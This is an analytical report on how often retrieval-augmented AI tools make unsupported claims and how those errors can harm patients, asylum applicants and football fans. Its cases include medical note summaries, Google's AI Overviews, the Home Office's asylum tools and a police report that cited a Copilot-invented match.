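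*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The system correctly answers 1889, then adds the length of the construction work and the number of rivets, which nobody asked for and the retrieved passage does not mention. Scoring that checks only the date gives this answer full marks, but the paper's own measure, the share of answers with any unsupported claim, counts it as a failure.

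### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Test | What counts as a failure | Counted by | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | False information or a misgrounded citation | Answer | Researchers with legal expertise | 17% to 33% |
| EBU | A significant issue of any of five kinds | Answer | Journalists | 45% |
| Xu and colleagues | No support on any cited page | Claim | Language model | 11% |
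| Agnoli and colleagues | No support on the pages cited for the statement | Cited statement | Classifier, corrected | 43% |

The rates in the last column, 11% for AI Overviews and 33% for Westlaw's legal tool, are a poor basis for judging which is safer, because the AI Overviews test used questions about trending topics and the Westlaw test used difficult points of US law. The rates were also counted differently. If AI Overviews' errors are counted by answer, as Magesh and colleagues did for Westlaw, the rate is 58%, which is higher than Westlaw's.

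Even when two studies use the same unit, their definitions can give opposite results for the same answer. An answer that correctly reports an outdated leaflet would fail the legal test but pass both tests of AI Overviews. A true statement with no citation would be incomplete under the legal test, might well be a sourcing problem for the EBU, and would not be counted in the support rate that Agnoli and colleagues calculated.

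A support rate also doesn't measure how often a system is right. Agnoli and colleagues scored the overviews against criteria written by physicians as well, and found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest. This may be because the model wrote its answers largely from its parameters and found the citations afterwards.

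Comparisons within a single study are much more reliable, because the questions, definitions and raters stay the same. Readers can reasonably conclude that Lexis+ AI did better than Westlaw's tool in spring 2024, or that Gemini had the worst sourcing of the four assistants in 2025. Neither result is strong evidence about the products on sale now. A benefits office choosing an assistant would learn more by testing each candidate on a few hundred of the office's own questions, including some that the office's documents cannot answer.

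### Compared with what?

People also misread documents and cite the wrong source, but none of these four studies had lawyers, journalists or doctors answer the same questions under the same conditions. The studies therefore don't show whether these systems do worse than the people who would otherwise do the work. A 17% hallucination rate might be better or worse than a junior lawyer's error rate on such difficult questions.

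Agnoli and colleagues compared AI Overviews with ordinary search results. The pages that ordinary search ranked highest scored slightly better on four of six measures of credibility, such as having an identifiable expert author. But the comparison was of source quality, and a reader could still draw the wrong conclusion from those pages.

Experts in these studies disagreed when they judged answers. The legal raters disagreed on about 15% of the answers that two people labeled. In the health study, physicians agreed with GPT-4.1 about whether an answer met a criterion slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.71 against 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). This much disagreement would make it hard to establish a difference of a few points between a person and a machine.

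A fair comparison would give people and systems the same questions and documents, and have raters score the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. It would also need to record how long the people took. A case handler with an hour may well find the right deadline more reliably than the assistant, but the office probably bought the assistant because case handlers have only five minutes for the task.

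## When does an unsupported claim become a safety hazard?

An unsupported claim becomes a safety hazard when acting on it could seriously hurt someone and nobody notices the error in time. Two systems with the same rate of unsupported claims can therefore do very different amounts of harm. Multiplying four numbers gives a rough estimate of the danger:

uncaught critical claims = answers × P(unsupported) × P(critical) × P(unnoticed)

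Each probability applies only to the cases left by the one before it, so P(critical) is the share of unsupported claims that could change an important decision, such as what dose of a drug to give. Suppose the benefits assistant gives 100,000 answers a year and 2% contain one unsupported claim. If 5% of those claims are critical and case handlers miss half of the critical ones, 50 critical claims a year go uncaught (100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5).

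The other rows of this table use equally invented figures and keep the same 2% rate:

| Use | Answers | Critical | Unnoticed | Uncaught critical claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits assistant | 100,000 | 5% | 50% | 50 |
| Museum guide | 100,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 2 |
| Drug-dose assistant, pharmacist checks | 100,000 | 50% | 5% | 50 |
| Drug-dose assistant, nobody checks | 100,000 | 50% | 100% | 1,000 |
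| Health answers in a search engine | 10 million | 5% | 90% | 9,000 |

These totals count opportunities for harm, not injuries, because some unsupported claims are true, some readers ignore them, and a wrong dose can be harmless or fatal. Expected harm is the total multiplied by the average harm from an uncaught claim. Published hallucination rates cover only the second of the four factors, and the last two are much harder to measure.

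### How many invented claims in medical notes are critical?

Medicine is a good place to test the estimate because doctors have graded errors by how they could affect a patient. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Like a RAG system, it was supposed to write only what the supplied text supported, although it did not search for anything. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

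Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something that the transcript did not support. Doctors graded 84 of these (44%) as major. Major errors of this kind appeared most often in the plan, the part of a note that sets out what colleagues and patients should do next. Almost a third of all the unsupported statements were negations, which typically contradicted what someone had said in the consultation.

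The 1.47% rate is lower than the benefits assistant's 2%, but the danger is far greater. Each note had about 29 sentences, and nearly half of the invented sentences were major. At these rates, 100,000 notes would contain roughly 18,700 major inventions, and about 9,300 would remain if doctors missed half.

That total is a poor guide to how a current product would perform, because GPT-4 is an old model and some of the 18 set-ups were failed experiments. When the team had the model extract a list of facts before writing, it produced 25 major inventions in 25 notes, compared with 4 under an earlier prompt. Two of the best set-ups produced 1 and 2 major inventions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and some of the prompts they tested came from the company's own product, so an independent repeat would be useful.

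They also graded errors on a grid adapted from medical-device safety, which combines how likely an error is with how bad its consequences could be. The grid's worst consequence is death or permanent incapacity for several patients. The grid represents severity better than a yes-or-no label like "critical", but it has no separate factor for whether a reader would notice the error.

Errors can also cluster on the most important facts. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined summaries of reports on a procedure that removes clots from arteries in the brain. About 45% of the hallucinations concerned which side the vessel was on, and another 31% concerned which vessel the doctors had reopened. The models were small, so their hallucination rates of 23% to 25% are weak evidence about leading systems. But the paper suggests that a model can easily combine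 sides and vessel names wrongly because these reports repeat them so often, and that explanation could apply more widely.

An overall groundedness score would hide such clustering. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a method for checking biomedical RAG answers, therefore reports a separate error rate for claims that link a drug to a disease or a side effect. This rate counts only claims labelled as contradicted, so it would not rise if an answer invented a side effect that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

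Few researchers have graded harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

### Do omissions do more harm than inventions?

Asgari and colleagues also found that the notes omitted relevant statements from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, and doctors graded 286 of those omissions as major.

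| | Total | Major | Share major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 191 | 84 | 44% |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 286 | 17% |

The researchers emphasise that an invention was much more likely than an omission to be major. But there were 3.4 times as many major omissions as major inventions, so inventions were potentially more harmful overall only if the average major invention was more than 3.4 times as harmful as the average major omission. The true ratio of major omissions to major inventions may be smaller, because a fact the doctor and patient discussed over several sentences could count as several omissions.

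Newer studies of real clinical work also found more omissions than inventions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians who used AI summaries inside a hospital record system. Most comments were positive, and when physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than inventions. But in one serious invention, a summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

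*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examined calls about people with a serious type of heart attack. Here too, raters described more omissions than inaccuracies. Several times, the summary recorded a drug as given when the referring doctor had said only that it was ready or under consideration. A receiving team that believed the summary might withhold a drug the patient had never received.

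Other unsupported claims in those summaries may have been harmless. The model sometimes inferred from a patient's vital signs that their circulation was stable. Raters marked this as a hallucination because nobody had said it on the call, but they did not report it as wrong.

The difference between inventions and omissions grows when we consider how likely each is to be noticed. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, point out that a doctor can check an invented diagnosis by following a link to the source, although many don't. If the search misses a diagnosis, there is no link to follow, and the only complete check is to read the patient's whole record, which the hospital bought the tool to avoid.

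Doctors may not be looking for omissions. In interviews that Roberts was still conducting, all eight clinicians raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until he asked. If doctors caught half of the major inventions that Asgari and colleagues counted and a tenth of the major omissions, 42 inventions and 257 omissions would go undetected, or about six times as many omissions. Those detection rates are guesses. Roberts and colleagues know of no large study of harm from omissions.

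In summaries of consultations and patient records, then, omissions seem to be the larger potential danger in total, even though a single hallucination is more dangerous than a single omission. This matters when a hospital buys a system, because a supplier can lower the hallucination rate by having the model write less, and the shorter summaries could leave out more allergies.

### Health advice in Google's AI Overviews

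When a patient reads an AI Overview at home, no clinician checks the answer before the patient acts on it. Agnoli and colleagues, who found poor support for cited statements in answers to health questions, also measured potentially harmful content. For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had named in advance at least one inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews contained such a claim. One claim the physicians named was advice to monitor blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days.

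General accuracy checks missed many of these errors. Among overviews that passed a check for factually incorrect information, 28% still made a mistake that physicians had anticipated. Missing content was again the more common problem and accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost.

An overview may have copied a harmful claim from a web page, so the 22.2% is not a rate of unsupported claims. The figure also comes from an automated grader, GPT-4.1. But the study also found that 17.6% of overviews on high-risk questions cited no source, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions, which is another reason to worry about whether readers would notice a problem. The difference was smaller for short questions.

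Many people don't ask a professional whether what they read is correct. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which over 80% of pregnant women said online information had at least a medium influence on their decisions. Only 42% said they checked it with their doctors. The researchers also tested 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care and found medical safeguards in 11% of the AI Overviews.

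In January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation into misleading health advice in Google's AI Overviews. Some of its examples matched cases that British health charities had collected in May 2025 in the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*. *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that experts described one example, dietary advice for people with pancreatic cancer, as "really dangerous". The Express Tribune (2026) also lists false information about women's cancer screening.

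These errors did not all have the same cause, and for some the published accounts are not enough to identify it:

| What the overview told readers | Why it could do harm | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| People with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods | Many need these foods to keep up their weight for treatment | Not established, because the accounts don't identify the cited sources |
| Certain liver test results are "normal" | Ranges vary between people and countries | Probably retrieval failure, with important context missing |
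| The Lullaby Trust worked with the company Purflo on a baby bed | The charity says Purflo sells products that conflict with its safe-sleep advice | Unsupported, since the charity found no such statement anywhere online |
| Eating one 500-calorie meal on some days is a reasonable diet | It could encourage starvation in people with eating disorders | Source error, since the charities blame poor nutrition advice online |
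| One form of progressive multiple sclerosis follows another | The two are separate diagnoses with different treatments | Possibly unsupported, since the charity suspects that the model guessed from the names "primary" and "secondary" |
| Wrong information about women's cancer screening | Patients might ignore symptoms | Not established |

The Purflo claim is the most clearly invented claim in the table. Agnoli and colleagues' example of the child with a bumped head is better established because people checked the cited pages.

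The liver example is harder to classify. The overview cited three American sources and one Indian source, and the charities said its ranges could differ from British ones by a factor of up to ten. They also said the first summary was accurate only for adult men. If the numbers matched the cited pages, the claims were supported but wrong for many readers. The overview also did not warn that someone with serious liver disease can have normal results.

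A Google spokesperson told The Independent (*Google removes multiple AI health summaries*) that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that, in many instances, the information was "not inaccurate" and was supported by good websites. That may be true of the liver ranges, but it doesn't answer the charities' complaint, because a British patient can come to harm by relying on an accurate American range.

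Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that Google had removed the AI Overviews for two searches about normal liver test results. The Independent reported that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced one. The British Liver Trust (2026) says it identified the problem in early 2025, so the overviews stayed up for most of a year after experts noticed it.

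The multiple sclerosis answer improved after the charity published a web page on that exact question, but staff had found the error only by chance. The charities' report describes many such dangers without identifying a patient who came to harm, but the lack of an identified case is weak evidence of safety. Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences.

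### Compared with having no such tool

A safety assessment has to specify what people would use instead of the tool, because that determines whether 50 uncaught critical claims a year are an improvement. If the same people would otherwise have made 200 equally serious mistakes, the tool prevents 150, but if they would have asked a pharmacist and made 10 such mistakes, it adds 40.

In law, Magesh and colleagues' results suggested that models with retrieval hallucinate less than models without it, but still produce many hallucinations. In medicine, the benefit of retrieval depends heavily on finding the right documents. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) tested a system that wrote chest X-ray reports with the help of reports on similar earlier X-rays. On a scale from 0 to 1 for identifying clinical findings correctly, the model scored 0.201 from the image alone, 0.402 with relevant reports and 0.043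 with mismatched ones.

The rate of unsupported findings traceable to retrieved reports rose from 0 to 0.76 even when the reports were relevant, and to 0.98 when they were mismatched. The findings appeared in the earlier reports, but a report on one patient does not establish anything about another. The experiment covered 100 cases and used LLaVA-1.5, an old general-purpose model, so newer systems may do much better. It still suggests that hospitals should test a system with bad search results as well as good ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) also notes that the gains from retrieval vary widely with the document collection and the search method.

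People also write flawed records, and comparisons between human and model-written notes give mixed results. Clinicians who wrote notes from the transcripts used by Asgari and colleagues made slightly more unsupported statements than the model but left out less. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, an older study, reports patient-safety scores of 4.06 out of 5 for model-written notes and 4.50 for physicians' notes.

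*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. Raters judged 8 of 256 records from DeepSeek, 5 of 256 from ChatGPT and 2 of 256 from physicians to have high potential for harm. The study reports the difference as statistically significant, but a chi-squared test that treats the three groups as independent gives p ≈ 0.16, so these counts are only weak evidence that the physicians were safer.

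There is less evidence of benefit from everyday use. Physicians in the hospital record study generally found the summaries useful, but their comments cannot show whether patients did better. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field, found that most estimates of time saved come from controlled tasks, and that the time doctors spend checking the output can cancel the savings.

For someone at home, the alternative to an AI answer may be another search result or no advice. Hu and colleagues found medical safeguards in only 7% of featured snippets, the passages that Google copies from web pages. That older feature was therefore no safer than AI Overviews in this respect. Menczer also credits AI systems with explaining medicine in plain language at any hour and helping people who face language or literacy barriers.

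Refusing to answer removes these benefits along with the errors. Suppose a correct answer is worth b, a wrong one does harm h, and a refusal does harm r. If p is the chance of a correct answer, answering is better than refusing when:

p × b − (1 − p) × h > −r, or p > (h − r)/(b + h)

Suppose a correct answer does 1 unit of good (b = 1) and a wrong answer does 9 units of harm (h = 9). If refusing does no harm, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If refusing does 2 units of harm, because some people give up looking for help, the threshold drops to 70%.

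Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to turn overviews off for questions that are too complex or risky, or to refer people to a doctor instead. In their study, the overviews recommended care with the right urgency for 94.9% of the 413 questions that called for an emergency referral. Turning them off for those questions would prevent 21 failures but remove about 392 correct referrals. An overview that gave no medical advice but told people how urgently to seek help could keep most of the benefit.

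## How can an unsupported claim affect a person's fundamental rights?

An unsupported claim can affect a person's fundamental rights when an official relies on it to make a decision about them. The risk is greater if the person never learns of the claim, because they may be the only one who could easily tell it is false. British asylum caseworkers use AI summaries that applicants never see, although nobody has publicly traced a wrong decision to one. A British police report supporting a ban on visiting football fans cited a match that never took place, a false claim that came from Microsoft Copilot.

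### How a false claim can stay hidden

Suppose a benefits office's AI assistant summarises an applicant's file and writes that she missed a medical assessment. Nothing in the file supports this, but the case handler believes it and refuses her application. If the refusal letter mentions the missed assessment, she can send proof that she attended. If the letter says only that she did not cooperate, she has to guess what the office thinks she did. Asking for her documents would not help, because none of them contains the claim.

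The claim may also influence the decision without appearing in the letter. A case handler who thinks the applicant skipped the assessment may read the rest of her application more sceptically and refuse it because her account of her illness seems unconvincing. The refusal would look like an ordinary judgement, and even the case handler might not realise that the summary had affected it.

One false sentence can interfere with several rights:

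| Right | How an unsupported claim can interfere with it |
|---|---|
| Asylum and protection from return to danger | An official underestimates the risk and refuses someone who needs protection |
| A fair hearing | The person cannot answer a claim that nobody has shown them |
| A reasoned decision | The official gives a reason that no evidence supports, or leaves out the claim that really mattered |
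| An effective remedy | The person can appeal but does not know which error to challenge |
| Non-discrimination | The system makes more errors about people from some countries or groups |
| Private life and reputation | A false statement about someone's health, beliefs or conduct enters an official record, and other officials repeat it |

Authorities may restrict some rights if they have a good enough reason, so a false claim can make an unjustified restriction look reasonable. Other rights, such as the protection from torture and inhuman or degrading treatment in Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, allow no exceptions. Article 3 also prevents a state from sending someone to a country where they would face a real risk of such treatment.

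### What an asylum caseworker has to decide

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, explains the test Home Office caseworkers apply. The caseworker first decides whether the applicant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that could lead to persecution, and whether they fear that persecution. The caseworker then decides whether persecution is reasonably likely if the applicant returns to their country. The caseworker must consider everything relevant in the applicant's account and in information about that country.

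The Home Office has a separate AI tool for each kind of evidence. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. It is given the transcript and does not search for anything. Asylum Policy Search is a RAG system that finds and summarises the department's country information in response to caseworkers' questions. Both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026).

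Suppose an applicant said in his interview that soldiers held him for three weeks after a demonstration, but the summary gives three days. The caseworker compares the summary with a supporting letter that gives three weeks, mistakes the summary's error for a contradiction in the applicant's account, and doubts his honesty. The person deciding the claim may not have conducted the interview, and so may not know what he said.

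A single sentence invented by Policy Search could do as much damage. A claim can succeed only if the applicant cannot live safely in any part of his country. If the tool invents a statement that people like him can live safely in the capital, the caseworker may refuse the claim even if they believe everything he said about the soldiers.

### What the pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools. Caseworkers recorded how long they spent on each case, and the department compared those who had the tool with those who did not.

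| | Case Summarisation | Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Cases handled with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases handled without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses the evaluation used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

Technical specialists checked all the interview summaries before caseworkers saw any of them, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. The evaluation does not separate those two faults, so the share with an unsupported claim could be much lower than 9%.

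Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion in both groups. They did not attribute any of the failed decisions to the tool. However, this screening kept the summaries that the specialists considered worst from reaching a caseworker, so the pilot does not show whether such summaries would cause harm.

Some caseworkers doubted even the summaries that had passed. Of the 26 survey respondents, six (23%) were not fully confident in the information. Most (77%) said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Some interviewees also complained that the summaries did not refer to passages in the transcript, which reduced the time they saved. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot simple.

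Policy Search users were more confident. They reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of respondents believed its answers represented the country notes accurately. Two people (5%) said they were not confident in its accuracy. But the barristers point out that confidence is a poor substitute for checking the answers against the notes, and the evaluation gives no error rate from such a check.

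The evaluation also did not measure how often caseworkers without the tools misread a transcript or missed something in a country note. A tired official reading 50 pages makes mistakes too, so the pilots cannot establish whether the tools increased the number of errors, even though a 9% failure rate sounds high for decisions this serious.

The case for speed is strong, because delay also harms applicants. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 cases were waiting for a first decision. If the savings from both tools can be added together, they come to an hour per case, or roughly 62,000 hours across that backlog. The Home Office warns that the pilots were small and relied on people's own records of their time.

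### More errors after the launch

Policy Search reached all caseworkers in July 2025, and Case Summarisation followed on 27 April 2026. A week before the second launch, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, still gave the error rate as 9%, the figure from the 2024 pilot.

Later checks produced a worse figure: *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked (22%) failed. If the department chose the summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. The department has not published its marking form, so a "fail" may not mean the same as removal during the pilot. The total also doesn't show how many of the 45 summaries contained invented material and how many only left something out.

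The larger change is that experts no longer check every summary. Open Rights Group's October 2026 investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, found that the department's experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Specialists had checked every summary in the pilot. The group also reports that nobody checks the quality of the text Policy Search generates. According to Norris, the department runs some tests of that tool, and caseworkers can report errors to a dedicated inbox. But testing a sample of answers does not protect an applicant whose caseworker receives a bad one.

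### Is it enough that humans decide?

In its main reply, the Home Office says that people make the decisions. A spokesperson said in October 2026 that trained caseworkers decide claims and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). Norris also told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim.

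A bad summary need not cause any harm if the caseworker carefully reads the whole transcript, because they will then see that the soldiers held the applicant for three weeks. The barristers accept that using a summary as an aid creates no legal problem if the caseworker also properly considers all of the original material.

The barristers doubt that caseworkers check summaries against every page of the transcript, because caseworkers with a summary reviewed transcripts 32% faster, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. A full check should take at least as long as reading the transcript without a summary, so the barristers suspect that caseworkers rely on the summary for some of what they would otherwise have read.

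That suspicion is reasonable, but the figures do not prove it. People read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and users described the summary as a refresher on the basis of a claim. The evaluation does not report how much of each transcript people read. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought a summary had influenced a decision, though people often fail to notice such influence. The barristers cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

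Even careful reading may leave many errors. If 22% of summaries are flawed and caseworkers correct nine out of ten of those, 22 of every 1,000 decisions would still rest partly on an uncorrected summary. The nine-in-ten rate is hypothetical, and many of the remaining flaws would be too minor to affect the result. Without a measurement of how often caseworkers catch errors, the rule that they must read everything is weak evidence that they do.

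Alsherif and Deen object that a human signature at the end does not undo the tools' earlier influence in determining which facts the caseworker saw first. They also say that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to check AI text against its source. That is compatible with a duty to read all the evidence, because someone can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. Caseworkers received training on Policy Search before its launch, but Norris confirmed in April 2026 that the department had no standard operating procedure for using it.

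The barristers suggest a tool that indexes the transcript instead of summarising it. For example, it might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as describing torture. The index could still miss a paragraph, but it would direct the caseworker to the applicant's own words and give the model much less opportunity to add anything. It would probably save less time than a summary.

### The legal opinion

The opinion, dated February 2026, concludes that the Home Office's use of the tools is probably unlawful in some respects and at risk of being unlawful in others. The barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, relied on public information and wrote before Case Summarisation had launched. Their opinion is advice to a campaign group, not a court judgment. It makes at least one doubtful assumption, that Policy Search does not cite its sources, although the pilot survey suggests that it does.

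**Return to danger.** Article 3 requires a state to assess the risk independently and rigorously before it removes anyone. The barristers think that leaving the decision to AI would breach this duty, but that using AI as an aid would not necessarily do so. The dispute is over safeguards. The assessment is unlikely to be rigorous enough if the tools create a risk that caseworkers will use false information or overlook important facts, and safeguards don't adequately reduce that risk. The barristers say a robust appeals process could be one safeguard.

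A caseworker must personally consider the applicant's testimony and the country information, so processing by a tool is not enough. If the tool's summary leaves out the applicant's account of torture and the caseworker does not read the transcript, the decision ignores relevant evidence. If the summary adds something false and the caseworker relies on it, the decision may be invalid because of a material error of fact. Courts also expect a refusal to show that the caseworker took proper account of everything in the applicant's favour, and a caseworker cannot take account of facts they never saw.

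A British public authority has a duty, known as the *Tameside* duty, to take reasonable steps to find out what it needs to know before it decides. The barristers argue that the Home Office had to measure the tools' error rates, their effect on the quality of decisions, the risk of bias and the merits of alternatives. They consider the pilot's quality check inadequate because it did not test whether the tools had picked out the relevant facts correctly.

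**A fair hearing.** The barristers believe that applicants have a right to know when the department uses AI in their case, and to see the summaries it produces. They conclude that failing to inform applicants is "likely to be unlawful". Norris confirmed in April 2026 that the department does not give applicants details of its processes or tools, and that its use of AI had not changed this.

The Home Office's justification is that a summary is only an extra aid, since the caseworker must still review the full transcript. This treats the summary much like the caseworker's own notes. The barristers reply that applicants are well placed to correct summaries of their own interviews, and that the consequences of an error are grave. Applicants can already obtain the transcript and audio recording, and Illingworth notes that they may correct the interview record. They can therefore correct the source,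 but not the summary that may influence how the caseworker reads it.

**Private life.** An asylum interview can cover a person's politics, religion and sexuality, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The law requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to see and correct it, except where using that right would damage immigration control. The barristers cannot see how correcting an interview summary would do that.

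**Discrimination.** The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality in the Case Summarisation pilot, but the sample was too small to test all the groups that matter. The barristers cite research suggesting that language models are less accurate about cultures that English-language texts rarely describe. An overall error rate could hide this problem. If 90 of 100 summaries concern one group and have a 5% error rate, while the other 10 concern another group and have a 50% error rate, the overall rate is only 9.5%. The department says its equality assessments show compliance with the law, but it has not published them.

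EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that Open Rights Group hopes the legal opinion will help applicants who believe AI played a part in their cases to challenge decisions. An applicant who has never heard of the tools is unlikely to challenge a decision on those grounds. The independent inspector of borders and immigration can examine the Home Office's practice without waiting for an applicant to complain, and has asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

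### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. West Midlands Police first planned for visiting fans to attend, but changed its position after studying the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. On 16 October, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, decided that visiting fans should receive no tickets. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and the police gave it a written report for that meeting.

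The chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the home secretary, listed eight inaccuracies in the report:

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch operation involved 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
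| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had mixed several sources together and presented the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One Dutch report mentions a single alleged assault on a driver |
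| They threw members of the public into the river | The person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Most of these errors made the visiting fans look more dangerous than the evidence showed, and the claim about the river presented a victim as one of the attackers. Cooke's main finding was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. He concluded that it affected how the police chose their recommendation and how strongly they argued for it. Some of the material had also bypassed the force's intelligence staff, who might have checked it.

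A police interviewee told the inspectors that the West Ham claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination". In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee, a committee of members of Parliament, reports seeing confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The report does not specify which ones, and people introduced at least some of the errors. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption".

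Cooke's letter and the committee's report both refer to a search, but neither establishes that Copilot searched the web, and neither records the wording of the query, any pages it retrieved or the answer it gave. Copilot may have produced the match from its parameters without retrieving anything. If it combined accurate pages about two real matches, the claim was unsupported in the sense used here, but if it repeated a false statement from a web page, this was a source error. The case is therefore good evidence that false output from an AI tool can enter an official report, but not a confirmed case of hallucination in RAG.

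The force also lost track of where the claim had come from. In December 2025, Guildford told the committee that it came from "social media scraping". In January 2026, he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about the use of Copilot, which was apparently unauthorised. But it criticised him for not finding out after MPs asked him directly.

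Guildford has since retired. In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) announced it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC sees signs of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, one officer and the staff member, and of possible misconduct by the other two officers. It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

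The ban applied to all of the visiting club's fans, including people who had never been to Amsterdam. They had no chance to answer the claims before losing their tickets. The police failed to consult representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community until after the decision, and the committee thought earlier talks might have revealed a different view of the fans. Neither Cooke nor the committee found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the force. But under British equality law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can be unlawful even without a discriminatory motive, unless the authority can justify it. False claims about violence could make such a rule seem justified when it isn't.

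The report also threatened the fans' reputation. Someone leaked it to the media, and an officer told inspectors that the force had used it to prepare its public messages. This does not settle whether an individual fan could sue over statements about a group.

### What do these cases prove about rights?

Nobody has publicly identified an applicant whom the Home Office wrongly refused, or returned to danger, because of an unsupported claim from either asylum tool. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because applicants don't know what the summaries contained. A judge might also read the transcript, believe the applicant and allow the appeal without anyone discovering that the caseworker's doubts came from a summary.

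The Home Office could investigate this itself by comparing the 45 failed summaries with the decisions in those cases and looking for refusals that repeat a mistake. It already logs the questions caseworkers ask Policy Search, so it could rerun a sample and compare the answers with the country notes and refusal letters. Rerunning a question may not reproduce the original answer, so ideally the department would keep the answers too.

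The evidence of a procedural wrong is stronger because it does not depend on finding a wrong outcome. If the barristers are right about fairness, the department acts unlawfully whenever it uses a summary without telling the applicant, even if the summary is perfect and the applicant receives asylum. A court could disagree, perhaps because it considers reading the full transcript enough protection. Whether caseworkers actually read it would then matter a great deal.

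In the police case, investigators confirmed that the claim was false and traced it to an AI tool, but it is much less clear that the claim changed the outcome. The invented match appeared in the report for 24 October, eight days after the group first decided on the ban. The IOPC says this report underpinned the decision, but it could only have helped to keep the ban in place.

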